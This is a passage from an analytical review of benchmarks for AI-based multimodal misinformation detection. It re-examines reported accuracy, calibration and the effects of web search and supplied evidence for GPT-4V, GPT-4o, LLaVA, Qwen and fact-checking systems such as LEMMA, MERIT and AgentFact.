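Geng and colleagues also used Google Translate to translate the prompt and claims into Chinese, German and Arabic. They tested only GPT-4V this way, because the makers of the open-weight models had trained and tested them mainly in English. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, and the last row gives the total number of "Deny" replies across all 1,570 claims.

| Test set | English | Chinese | German | Arabic |
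|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauxtography | 82.1 | 75.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| COSMOS | 80.0 | 72.5 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| MOCHEG | 83.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Post-4V | 73.7 | 68.3 | 64.5 | 69.4 |
| "Deny" replies | 68 | 104 | 191 | 866 |

More than half of the Arabic replies fall under "Deny", but most of these "Deny" replies can't have been refusals to judge the claim. On MOCHEG, GPT-4V gave about 394 correct verdicts in Arabic, but only 227 of its replies fell outside "Deny". At least 167 "Deny" replies must therefore have contained a correct verdict and lacked only the explanation or the confidence level.

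Geng and colleagues call the accuracy in the new languages comparable to that in English, which seems generous for drops of 4 to 15 points. Machine translation may account for some of the loss. German did worse than Arabic on three of the four sets, which is hard to explain by a lack of German training text.

### Showing the model solved examples

In a further experiment, which was no longer zero-shot, Geng and colleagues first gave LLaVA-13b one or two solved examples with explanations by GPT-4V. They wanted LLaVA to check the facts rather than whether the picture matched the words. LLaVA could accept only one image at a time, so they stacked the example pictures and the test picture into one.

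With one example, accuracy on Fauxtography rose from 52.8% to as much as 61.8%. A second example did not consistently raise it further. On MOCHEG, examples helped only slightly at best. With three of the four sets of examples, LLaVA's firm verdicts were between 60.6% and 64.8% accurate, compared with 61.5% without examples.

LLaVA's vocabulary changed far more than its accuracy. It used the word "manipulated" 4 times in its MOCHEG explanations when given no examples, 170 times when given one and 193 times when given two. After one example, it correctly called a picture of Joe Biden with a gun a manipulation, but it still accepted the Obama T-shirt. The examples seem to have made LLaVA more suspicious of pictures in general without giving it a new way to tell which ones were fake.

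### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A fact-checker could work with a fallible model if its confidence level showed which answers to trust. *Expected calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

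ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 95% confidence and gets eight right, and ten with 75% confidence and gets seven right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 points.

GPT-4V had a smaller error than LLaVA-13b on all four datasets: 7.8 points against 30.2 on Fauxtography, 4.4 against 15.3 on COSMOS, 4.9 against 22.8 on MOCHEG, and 11.8 against 28.5 on Post-4V. LLaVA's confidence was mostly between 70% and 90%, but it was right on only 52% to 68% of the claims.

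A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. For example, a model that always stated 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have an error of zero. GPT-4V was fairly close to this pattern, since most of its confidence levels were above 80%. Its accuracy rose with its confidence, but it was as confident about the burned dog and Notre-Dame as about the Obama T-shirt.

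### Newer models on *M4FC*

For *M4FC*, Geng and colleagues collected claims from 22 fact-checking organisations and tested two smaller closed-source models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, and three open-weight models. They instructed the models not to refuse or answer "not enough information", so the results cannot show whether refusals had become rarer. GPT-4o-mini did often refuse a related task, which was to guess why someone had posted a picture.

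Only 5.9% of the claims in the dataset are true. To make the test more balanced, GPT-4o wrote true captions from the known date, place, people and event in each picture. Replacing some of the false claims with these captions raised the share of true claims to 26%. The new captions are longer than the real claims (109 characters on average, compared with 77) and contain more names, so a model could in principle recognise them by style.

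On the English claims with these captions and no web evidence, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 74.9 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 69.1. With the original claims, they scored 71.9 and 68.8. These gaps of about six and three points are much smaller than the 12 to 30 points between GPT-4V and LLaVA-13b, but GPT-4o-mini was not OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

Accuracy on the original claims was 60.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 54.8% for Qwen. Because so few of the claims were true, always answering "false" would probably have scored much higher. *M4FC* describes its F1 as a macro-F1, but that is hard to reconcile with the accuracy, precision and recall it reports on such an imbalanced set. The F1 scores are safer for comparing the models with each other than for judging how good they are.

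The language gap persisted for some models. InternVL2.5-8B and Llama-3.2-11B did much worse across ten languages than in English. Both closed-source models did about as well as in English, and Qwen did slightly better.

### Newer models on *MMFakeBench*

*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,000 pairs of pictures and texts, many made with AI tools. The text is false in 30% of pairs, the picture is altered or generated in 10%, the picture and text do not belong together in 30%, and the remaining 30% are real. Models chose among these four labels, and Liu and colleagues then merged the three kinds of fake to get a real-or-fake score. The table shows closed-book results on the 1,000 validation pairs.

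| Model | Macro-F1, four labels | Accuracy, real or fake | Macro-F1, real or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA, 7 billion parameters | 11.5 | 70.0 | 41.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 12.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 25.7 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4V | 51.0 | 75.6 | 72.3 |
| Human participants | 35.9 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

VILA labeled every item as the same kind of fake, so its 70% accuracy is simply the share of fakes. Other small open-weight models therefore repeated LLaVA-7b's pattern of giving one constant answer in the earlier study, although VILA's answer was a different one. The largest LLaVA could tell real from fake to some extent, but it almost never identified false text as the problem, with an F1 of 5.8 for that label.

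Missing knowledge was only part of the reason. Liu and colleagues had the same model check the text, the picture and the match between them in separate steps, still without outside evidence. Its F1 for false text rose to 16.5, and its four-label score rose from 25.7 to 36.0.

A closed-source model can also give one-sided answers. In *MERIT*, Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025) removed everything except the final judging step from a system built on GPT-4o-mini. The reduced system called every fake pair and 97% of the real pairs misinformation. Its F1 for the misinformation label was 82.7, higher than the full system's, but its average recall over the two labels was 51.3%, about the same as guessing. This is probably because the judging step accepts a pair as real only if it has passed three earlier checks, which had been removed.

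Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST-VL*, report higher real-or-fake scores for newer closed-source models on MMFakeBench. GPT-4o reached 83.1% accuracy and OpenAI's o1 83.9%, compared with 71.6% for LLaVA-NeXT and 67.0% for Qwen2-VL, both open-weight. The models may have been given outside evidence, because the paper's own detector uses retrieved evidence. Both closed-source models scored more than 11 points above the open-weight ones, which is a fair comparison if all four were tested under the same conditions.

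Much larger open-weight models can come closer. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) compares GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on DGM4, a collection of news pictures and captions with edited faces and words. GPT-4o led by less than 2.5 points on every measure. But both models scored only around 60% on several measures, so the near-tie may only mean that neither could do the task well. Spotting an edited face also depends more on visual perception than on knowledge of the world.

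## Experiments that add search results to the post

Most of GPT-4V's errors in the closed-book test by Geng and colleagues came from missing knowledge. A web search can supply some of that knowledge, but search results, unlike evidence selected by human fact-checkers, can be irrelevant, wrong or copied from the rumour itself.

### Four ways to search

*Text search* sends the post's words to a search engine and collects text from the pages it returns. For the Wizards post, it would find playoff records that contradict the claim. It is much weaker against a borrowed photo. A search for the Lahore photo's caption would return many accurate accounts of people falling from the World Trade Center, but these would not show where the photo came from.

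*Picture search* uses the same words to find images, which the model compares with the one in the post. This can expose a photo that looks nothing like the real event. But people who reuse a photo usually choose one that resembles the event, so the comparison often fails to reveal the misuse.

*Reverse image search* looks for web pages where a picture has appeared. The fact-checking system in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) sends the picture to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 pages, each with a thumbnail of the matching image. The system estimates when each page appeared, discards any later than the claim, and gives the model at most nine of the rest. A 2013 report on the Lahore fire would show that photo's real origin. The search can also find the original of an altered photo. A newly generated image has no earlier source to find, although someone may already have reported that it is fake.

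Google Lens only finds copies that Google has indexed. Many of the matches in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* were Facebook and Instagram posts that block automated readers, so the system got no text from them. Tracing videos is harder. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), searching 16 frames from each video with Google Lens found the original source of 26% of videos, while repeated text searches found up to 60%.

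With *question search*, the model writes questions about details it flags as doubtful, such as when the Wizards last won a playoff series, and then searches for the answers. A narrow search can find a fact that a search for the whole post would miss, but only if the model flags the right detail.

*LEMMA* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind. GPT-4V first judged the post without outside evidence and decided whether a search was needed. If so, GPT-4V wrote a headline and several questions to use as search queries, and also received the titles of pages where Google had found the picture. It then discarded off-topic pages, copied out relevant passages and judged the post again. If the evidence was inconclusive, it kept its first answer.

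LEMMA reached 82.4% accuracy on a set of Twitter posts and 82.8% on Reddit posts, compared with 75.7% and 75.4% for the best closed-book prompts. Without reverse image search, its accuracy fell by about four points on each. Searching for every post, instead of only those GPT-4V flagged as needing evidence, also lowered accuracy, by 1.5 and 2.5 points.

### Eight searches on the same 240 posts

In August 2025, Xiao, Han and colleagues published a more systematic comparison using *XFacta*, their dataset of 1,200 real and 1,200 fake posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025. The real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. BBC-certified journalists or Community Notes had flagged the fake ones as false.

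They compared the searches on a development set of 120 real and 120 fake posts. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash, both closed-source, and the much smaller open-weight Qwen-VL-7B. Each overall score has a sampling error of about three percentage points.

| Search | GPT-4o, all posts | GPT-4o, real posts | GPT-4o, fake posts | Gemini, all posts | Qwen, all posts |
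|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 60.8 |
| Text search | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 |
| Picture search | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 62.2 |
| Reverse image search | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| Question search for text | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 56.1 |
| Question search for images | 69.2 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 71.9 | 55.8 |
| Text search, DuckDuckGo | 84.2 | 94.2 | 74.2 | 79.2 | 64.0 |
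| Picture search, DuckDuckGo | 76.3 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 53.0 |
| News search, DuckDuckGo | 84.2 | 80.0 | 88.3 | 75.3 | 68.4 |

Adding results from a Google text search gave GPT-4o its best overall score. With these results, it correctly classified 56 more real posts but 17 fewer fake ones.

Without evidence, GPT-4o detected 90.8% of the fake posts, but partly because it labeled most posts fake (168 of 240). Adding text search raised the share of its "fake" verdicts that were correct from 65% to 97%, while the share of its "real" verdicts that were correct fell from 85% to 81%. In a set where half the posts are fake, someone using the system with text search could therefore rely on its "fake" verdicts, but about one in five of its "real" verdicts would be wrong.

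Xiao and colleagues attribute the losses on fake posts to out-of-context images. The text of such a post often describes a real event, so a text search confirms the event but provides no information about the picture. GPT-4o then treats the whole post as confirmed and changes its correct answer of "fake" to "real".

The results by type suggest that this accounts for only about half of the damage. Going by the percentages, text search led GPT-4o to classify correctly 8 fewer of the 48 out-of-context posts, 6 fewer of the 56 with misleading text and 3 fewer of the 29 with altered or generated pictures. (Some posts have more than one label.) Text search ought to help with misleading text, but relevant pages can repeat the claim, leave out the decisive detail or disagree with each other (*SAFE-MR*, 2026).

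With reverse image search, GPT-4o caught all 29 altered or generated pictures but only 40 of the 48 out-of-context ones, down from 45 with no evidence, even though out-of-context images are where this search should do best. Xiao and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's tendency to flag posts as misinformation inflated the score without evidence, and that its average confidence on the out-of-context posts rose from 77% to 85% with reverse image search. They are right about the tendency, but confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy here. GPT-4o was most confident on these posts with question search for text, at 89%, and got only 29 of the 48 right.

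They also prefer reverse image search to picture search based on reading individual answers, even though picture search got one more post right on out-of-context images. In the answers they describe, reverse image search found pages containing the same picture, while picture search returned loosely similar scenes.

### Does evidence always help?

Adding search results lowered accuracy in six of the 24 combinations of model and search in Xiao and colleagues' table, although they write that all types of evidence consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4o lost 1.6 points, or four posts, with question search for images, and Qwen lost accuracy with five of the eight searches. Many of these losses are within sampling error, but the improvement was hardly consistent.

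Text search raised Gemini's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3%. As with GPT-4o, the whole gain came from real posts, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 98.3%, while accuracy on fake posts barely changed. Reverse image search improved Gemini's accuracy on fake posts more than any other search did, from 65.0% to 74.1%.

Qwen already tended to label posts as real, and text search made this worse. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.7% on real posts but fell from 44.4% to 38.1% on fake ones, leaving its overall score about a point lower. DuckDuckGo's news search raised its score to 68.4%, so Qwen could still make some use of evidence. Xiao and colleagues say that the news search did not bring the improvement they expected, but it gave Qwen its best result and raised GPT-4o's accuracy on real posts by 29 points while lowering it on fake ones by only 2.5.

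Question search did worse than plain text search for GPT-4o and Gemini. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the questions just paraphrased the caption. When a question missed the problem with a fake post, the answer could make the model confident in the wrong verdict.

### Filtering what the search returns

Xiao and colleagues tried two filters on GPT-4o's evidence. Removing untrustworthy websites raised accuracy by one to two points for text search, picture search and reverse image search. Having GPT-4o extract only the relevant passages added less than half a point for text and picture search but 3.4 points for reverse image search, whose pages often contain much unrelated text. No single gain is much larger than the sampling error, though accuracy rose in all six comparisons.

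The website filter works because a single page from a low-credibility site can lead a model to accept a post despite obvious warning signs. In one case, such a page led GPT-4o to accept a post that was explicitly worded as an unconfirmed rumour.

Extracting passages can also lead a model to accept a claim without enough evidence. One post said that workers had removed security barriers for repairs before a truck attack in New Orleans. Given full pages, GPT-4o called the claim questionable because they did not mention the removal. Given only the extracted passages, it accepted the claim, citing reports of the attack and discussions about installing permanent barriers. Xiao and colleagues count this as a success for extraction, but those passages do not show that anyone had removed the barriers.

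In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) give an example of an unreliable source leading their detector to a wrong verdict. A post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photo showed the University of Ottawa. The search returned a partisan website that repeated the story, and the detector judged the post correct. They removed sites with poor credibility ratings from their evidence, but about half of the remaining pages had no rating.

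Half of the articles that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrieved had appeared after the post, so a detector working in the first hours of a rumour would not have them. When they allowed only earlier articles, scores fell by up to three points for eight of the nine general-purpose models they tested. Neither of the filters in *XFacta* is based on dates, so its results may be somewhat better than a model could achieve on the day of a post. Some researchers also exclude published verdicts. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, blocks fact-checking websites during the search.

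### Combining text search and reverse image search

Text search can confirm that the event happened, and reverse image search can reveal where the picture came from. A model with both should catch out-of-context images without flagging every true story as misinformation. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave their three models both kinds of evidence, after removing results from untrustworthy sites.

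At first this did not improve GPT-4o's scores. When asked to reason through all the evidence at once, it scored 98.3% on real posts and 78.3% on fake ones, the same as with filtered text search alone. In one example from the paper, it overlooked the page that revealed the picture's origin.

When GPT-4o assessed each kind of evidence separately and then combined its assessments, its accuracy on fake posts rose to 90.8%, and its accuracy on real posts was 91.7%. It had earlier reached the same accuracy on fake posts by tending to label posts fake, but its accuracy on real posts was then only 50.8%. This is the best evidence in *XFacta* that reverse image search is useful, though the improvement also depended on how the model handled the search results.

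The method did not suit every model. Gemini scored 81.3% with it, the lowest of the four methods Xiao and colleagues tried, and 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Qwen scored highest, at 67.1%, when it answered several differently worded prompts and then combined the answers. With both searches and a single chain of reasoning, it scored 54.8%, six points below its score with no evidence.

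They then ran the step-by-step method on the 2,160 posts they had kept aside for testing.

| Model | Access | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed-source | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed-source | 83.0 |
| Qwen-VL, 72 billion parameters | open-weight | 81.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | closed-source | 78.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-lite | closed-source | 76.2 |
| Qwen-VL, 7 billion parameters | open-weight | 65.0 |

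The larger model did better in all three families, and the larger Qwen beat both Gemini models. That ranking may understate Gemini's performance, since the step-by-step method had been Gemini's weakest on the development set. But the 16-point difference between the two Qwen models strongly suggests that the smaller one's poor results with evidence came more from its size than from its being open-weight. LEMMA, running on GPT-4o, scored 77.3% on the same test posts. It correctly labeled 90.8% of the fake posts but only 63.9% of the real ones.

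### Where the real posts came from

The main weakness of *XFacta* is that its real and fake posts come from different kinds of accounts. Xiao and colleagues matched the two groups by topic and the general appearance of the pictures, but not by writing style or how widely the press had covered the story.

GPT-4o called half of the real posts fake when it had no evidence, so style alone did not reveal the answer to it. Press coverage is a more serious problem. When CNN posts about an event, other newsrooms usually report it, and text search will find their reports. Xiao and colleagues exclude results from the websites they used to build the dataset, but the search can still return results from all other outlets. A model could do well by answering "real" whenever several news sites describe the same event, but that rule would fail for a true post by someone who photographed a minor local accident.

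They also tested their detector on 1,200 claims that Snopes had checked between July 2024 and July 2025. The true and false claims in this set come from the same source, and accuracy was still 89.2%. This only partly answers the objection, because the searches may have returned Snopes's own verdicts, a leak like the one in MR2.

Papadopoulos and colleagues took all 5,704 of their posts, both true and false, from Community Notes and left out altered and generated images. They gave nine general-purpose models passages found through text searches and reverse image searches. The models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached a macro-F1 of only 54 to 61, while guessing would give about 50.

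This dataset is difficult for other reasons too. Someone thought each of its true posts needed a note, so many of them probably looked doubtful. Some labels are also questionable. One post labelled misinformation was a joke that a speaker behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube, and only 7 of 192 raters had found its note helpful. On the 120 test posts where raters agreed most strongly, the open-weight Gemma 4 did best of the nine models, with a macro-F1 of 68, which is still about 20 points below GPT-4o's accuracy on *XFacta*. The two measures differ, but they should be close on balanced sets like these, so *XFacta* probably makes the problem look easier than it is.

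Which type of search helps most also depends on the posts. In *RW-Post* (2026), a fact-checking system's F1, weighted by how common each label is, fell from 0.629 to 0.469 without text search but only to 0.603 without its image search and analysis. Papadopoulos and colleagues made the same comparison with a small detector they had trained. Removing text search did more harm over all test posts, but on the 200 posts with high agreement among raters, removing reverse image search lowered the score by six points and removing text search lowered it by only one. This fits a dataset made up largely of genuine pictures with misleading descriptions.

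### MERIT and its 249 mistakes

In October 2025, Shopnil and colleagues presented a system that they first called MIRAGE and later MERIT. It divides the task into four stages, all performed by GPT-4o-mini:

1. It examines the picture for signs of generation or editing.
2. It decides whether the picture shows what the headline describes fully, partly or not at all.
3. It writes nine questions in three rounds, searches for each on DuckDuckGo and answers them with citations.
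4. It applies fixed rules to the results. A false headline, a generated picture or a completely wrong picture is each enough for a verdict of misinformation. To pass as genuine, a post needs a supported headline, an authentic picture and a good enough match between them.

MERIT bases later questions on earlier answers. To check the claim that the United Nations Charter was signed on 26 April 1945, it first looked up the date and found 26 June. It then searched for details of the June ceremony. MERIT has no reverse image search, so its web evidence helps mainly in checking the text.

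Shopnil and colleagues tested MERIT on the 1,000 validation pairs of MMFakeBench, 70% of which are fake. They compared it with MMD-Agent, the step-by-step method that Liu and colleagues built for the same benchmark. In this test, MMD-Agent used Wikipedia lookups, and both methods ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives percentages, and the last column is the average of the previous two.

| System | F1 for "misinformation" | Real pairs correct | Fake pairs correct | Average |
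|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | 81.7 | 65.7 | 79.1 | 72.4 |
| MERIT without web search | 78.7 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| MMD-Agent | 78.8 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 72.2 |

MERIT leads MMD-Agent by almost three points on F1, which Shopnil and colleagues attribute to its design. But this F1 covers only the "misinformation" label, and a system can score well on it by calling nearly everything misinformation. MERIT's judging step alone did this and beat the full system. Averaged over real and fake pairs, MERIT and MMD-Agent score almost the same. GPT-4o-mini also refused to analyse the picture in 93.1% of cases under MMD-Agent's prompts, so even MERIT's large lead on altered and generated pictures may be largely due to prompt wording.

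MERIT's headline comparison is even weaker. The paper reports a lead of 7.65 points over MMD-Agent running on GPT-4V, but the 74.0 it gives for MMD-Agent must be a macro-F1, given that system's accuracy. MERIT's own macro-F1 works out to about 71, lower than MMD-Agent's.

MERIT's search over the open web may still have helped it detect false text. Wikipedia gave MMD-Agent too little information for 54.6% of its text checks. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on false and true texts from MMFakeBench. Its accuracy was 63% without tools, 71% with Wikipedia and 75% with Google. But newer models have overtaken MERIT overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 86.7% real-or-fake accuracy on the benchmark without tools, compared with 75.1% for MERIT.

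Web search had the opposite effect in MERIT from the one in *XFacta*. It helped MERIT catch 47 more of the 300 false texts but also produced 32 more false alarms among the 300 real pairs, probably because these real pairs are much harder to confirm. A third of the real pairs in MMFakeBench come from Reddit posts and from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos with plain descriptions, which no news site would report on. Under MERIT's rules, a headline passes only if there is support for it, so search clears true posts that the press has covered but can cause false alarms on true posts without coverage.

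Shopnil and colleagues reviewed all 249 of MERIT's mistakes (103 false alarms and 146 missed fakes) and described three patterns. A weak match between headline and picture caused 61% of the false alarms. News outlets often use stock photos or pictures that do not show every detail of a story. MERIT flagged a genuine report about a beached whale because the photo showed a whale but was not enough to confirm the location.

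Sparse web coverage caused other false alarms. MERIT rejected a true story about Northwestern University's football team winning the Gator Bowl because its searches found little about the game and it treated the lack of results as evidence against the claim.

In the remaining pattern, generated images were realistic enough to pass the visual check. These images probably explain only a small share of the missed fakes, because MERIT missed just 8 of the 100 pairs whose main fault was a false picture, compared with 47 of the 300 with false text and 91 of the 300 where picture and text did not belong together. Reverse image search might have traced some of those 91 pictures to their original stories, but it would not have helped where Liu and colleagues had created the mismatch by changing a word in the caption.

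## Tests with fact-checkers' own evidence, and the difficulty of "unverified"

A system that searches the web can fail to find the evidence, or find it and draw the wrong conclusion. MERIT's error about the Gator Bowl looks like a failed search, but its score does not measure how often GPT-4o-mini would have misjudged good evidence. Researchers can test this by giving a model the evidence that a human fact-checker used, so that the remaining errors are mostly failures to use that evidence.

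*RW-Post* makes this comparison on real posts. Danni Xu and three colleagues started from 13,000 Snopes articles published between 2017 and 2024. From each article, GPT-4o extracted the original post, its picture, the main steps of the fact-checker's reasoning and the evidence for each step. The team dropped claims that did not depend on a picture, and pictures stamped with a word such as "fake".

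The test set has 1,268 claims labelled true, false or unproven (the dataset's term for unverified). The published scores imply that 814 are false, 383 true and 71 unproven. Another 218 claims, which Snopes had rated outdated or partly true, are in a separate set, so the main test leaves out many awkward cases.

Models are tested on these claims closed-book, with supplied evidence, or with evidence they have to find themselves on the open web. The supplied evidence is a fixed list of short descriptions, each with a link to its source.

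One claim is that a photograph shows 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution. The fact-checker's evidence is the original Getty Images caption, which describes a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou for convicted criminals. A model that receives this caption only has to detect the contradiction. AgentFact, the team's search system, found a page of stock photos of death-row inmates and a general text on China's anti-corruption campaign. AgentFact correctly answered "false", although neither page identified the picture.

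### AgentFact and the rules against leaked answers

AgentFact divides the work among five roles, all of which use GPT-4o-mini as the language model: planning the check, searching for text, analysing the picture, weighing the evidence and writing an explanation. It rates each website as reliable, unreliable, satirical or unsure, and uses reverse image search to look for signs of editing or a false caption.

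AgentFact stops when it reaches a verdict of true or false with high confidence, or after twelve reasoning steps, according to an earlier version of the paper (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal Fact-Checking*). If it reaches "unproven" before the twelfth step, it searches again. When it runs out of things to look up, it makes a new plan.

To keep Snopes's verdicts out of the search results, the team blocked known fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the fact-check. The search could still return a newspaper article that debunked the post before Snopes did.

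### Scores with and without the evidence

The table gives percentages. Weighted F1 depends mostly on the false claims here, because they are the most common. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

| System | Condition | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | closed-book | 25.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | evidence supplied | 85.1 | 67.8 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | closed-book | 16.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 |
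| LLaVA-1.5 | evidence supplied | 47.9 | 40.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | closed-book | 18.2 | 22.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | evidence supplied | 42.3 | 35.2 | 44.0 |
| AgentFact | open web | 65.5 | 48.7 | 57.8 |
| DEFAME | open web | 51.4 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| LEMMA | open web | 45.6 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Always "false" | none | 50.2 | 26.1 | 64.2 |

The figures for the three individual models come from runs without the picture. Adding the picture changed GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1 by less than a point when the model also had evidence.

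AgentFact, LEMMA and DEFAME, another search system, all ran on GPT-4o-mini, which makes their scores easier to compare. Searching with AgentFact gained about 40 points of weighted F1 over the closed-book score, or two thirds of what the fact-checker's evidence gained. AgentFact lost the other 20 points by not finding the right evidence, or by not recognising it among irrelevant pages. Even with the fact-checker's evidence, the model was about 15 points short of a perfect score.

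This breakdown is approximate because the open-web systems and GPT-4o-mini may not have been tested on exactly the same claims. The earlier version of the paper gives the same scores for AgentFact but describes a test set of 1,436 claims.

Always answering "false", shown in the last row of the table, scores twice the weighted F1 of closed-book GPT-4o-mini. It also beats both open-weight models on weighted F1 and accuracy when they are given evidence, though not on macro-F1. If the open-web claims have a similar mix of labels, it beats AgentFact on accuracy as well.

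AgentFact probably lost many points by answering "unproven" too often. Xu and colleagues report that the system had a weighted precision of 79.1% but a weighted recall of only 57.8%. Too many "unproven" answers would produce such a gap because they lower recall for true and false claims but directly reduce precision only for the "unproven" label, which has very little weight in the average.

### Results by label

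| Model | Condition | False claims recognised | True claims recognised | Unproven claims recognised | F1 for "unproven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | closed-book | 7.5 | 76.2 | 49.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | evidence supplied | 84.0 | 95.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | closed-book | 2.2 | 71.4 | 46.0 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | evidence supplied | 27.7 | 97.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | closed-book | 3.8 | 95.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
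| Qwen2-VL | evidence supplied | 24.1 | 91.6 | 20.5 | 12.2 |

In the closed-book test, all three models correctly classified most true claims but very few false ones. Most of GPT-4o-mini's answers can be reconstructed from its recall and F1 scores. It labelled only about 65 claims false, and those labels were nearly always correct. Of the 814 false claims, it labelled roughly 410 true and roughly 340 unproven.

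GPT-4o had the opposite tendency on *XFacta*, where it called most posts fake when given no evidence. The labels may explain part of the difference. On *XFacta*, "fake" was the only label for a doubtful post, while here the model could also answer "unproven". That does not explain why GPT-4o-mini accepted half of the false claims. The picture might have helped with some of them, but the model's closed-book weighted F1 with the picture was still only 30.7.

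Given the fact-checkers' evidence, GPT-4o-mini recognised 84% of the false claims. The two open-weight models recognised less than 30% of the false claims but more than 90% of the true ones. They apparently treated evidence about a claim as support for it, even when the evidence contradicted the claim.

For unproven claims, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 49.3% to 31.0% while its F1 doubled. This is possible because F1 also depends on how often the model uses the label:

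F1 = 2 × correct answers / (times the model used the label + claims with that label)

The model answered "unproven" about 463 times without evidence and was right 35 times. With evidence, it gave this answer about 90 times and was right 22 times.

Closed-book: 2 × 35 / (463 + 71) = 0.131

With evidence: 2 × 22 / (90 + 71) = 0.273

A random 463 of the 1,268 claims would include about 26 unproven ones, so the model's 35 was not much better than chance. A random 90 would include about five, and the model found 22 with the evidence. The evidence made its "unproven" answers much more informative, though they covered fewer of the unproven claims.

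An F1 of 27.3 is still low. GPT-4o-mini labelled 49 of the 71 unproven claims true or false. Its other scores imply that it called between 16 and 33 of those true, so it was not simply treating a lack of proof as disproof. It also answered "unproven" for at least 50 claims that Snopes had found false.

### Limits of the comparison

The fact-checker who chose the evidence already knew the answer. Snopes articles present the material that led to their verdict and leave out most of the searches that led nowhere. GPT-4o then wrote the descriptions from articles that state the verdict. The description for the Wenzhou photo reads "original caption confirming sentencing rally of convicted criminals", which partly interprets the evidence for the model. The score of 85.1 is therefore better read as a rough upper limit for GPT-4o-mini than as a forecast of how it would do with evidence from a good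 search.

Unproven claims benefit less from this selection because no single document can establish that nobody has found enough evidence, whereas one caption can refute a claim. The model has to infer the lack of evidence from a list of partial findings, and it cannot tell whether the list is short because the fact-checker found nothing more or because the article was brief.

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL are small models, with about seven billion parameters each, and were old by 2026. Their scores also exclude answers in the wrong format. Only 50.3% of Qwen2-VL's answers and 86.2% of LLaVA's followed the required structure, compared with all of GPT-4o-mini's. If badly formatted answers counted as wrong, accuracy with evidence would fall from 44.0% to about 22% for Qwen2-VL and from 47.9% to about 41% for LLaVA. These lower figures are minimums, because some of the badly formatted answers may have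 contained a correct verdict.

Larger open-weight models have done better with outside material on text claims. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) uses the labels true, false and unverifiable. Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) had a macro-F1 of 26.5 without outside material and 63.1 with retrieved fact-checks, while Llama 3.3 (70 billion) rose from 30.3 to 52.6. These scores are lower than one might expect given that the retrieved material included the fact-checkers' own ratings, which the leakage rules in *RW-Post* would have blocked. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 49.2, only 2.5 points below the 70-billion version, so size alone may not explain why the open-weight models in *RW-Post* did so badly.

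### "I do not know" and "nobody can know yet"

Most of GPT-4o-mini's 463 closed-book "unproven" answers were wrong according to Snopes, but many were reasonable as statements about what the model could establish from a short text.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the state of not knowing relative to a model's internal knowledge, K. A statement counts as neither true nor false for the model if K supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough. With a single threshold t for simplicity, this means

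P(claim | K) < t and P(not claim | K) < t

A fact-checker's "unverified" depends on the evidence that anyone could obtain on a given date, rather than on the model's background knowledge, K. A claim is often unverified by one of these standards but not the other. A model may have no information about a claim that was settled decades ago with archival evidence, or its training data may include the answer to a claim that was still open when the fact-checker labelled it.

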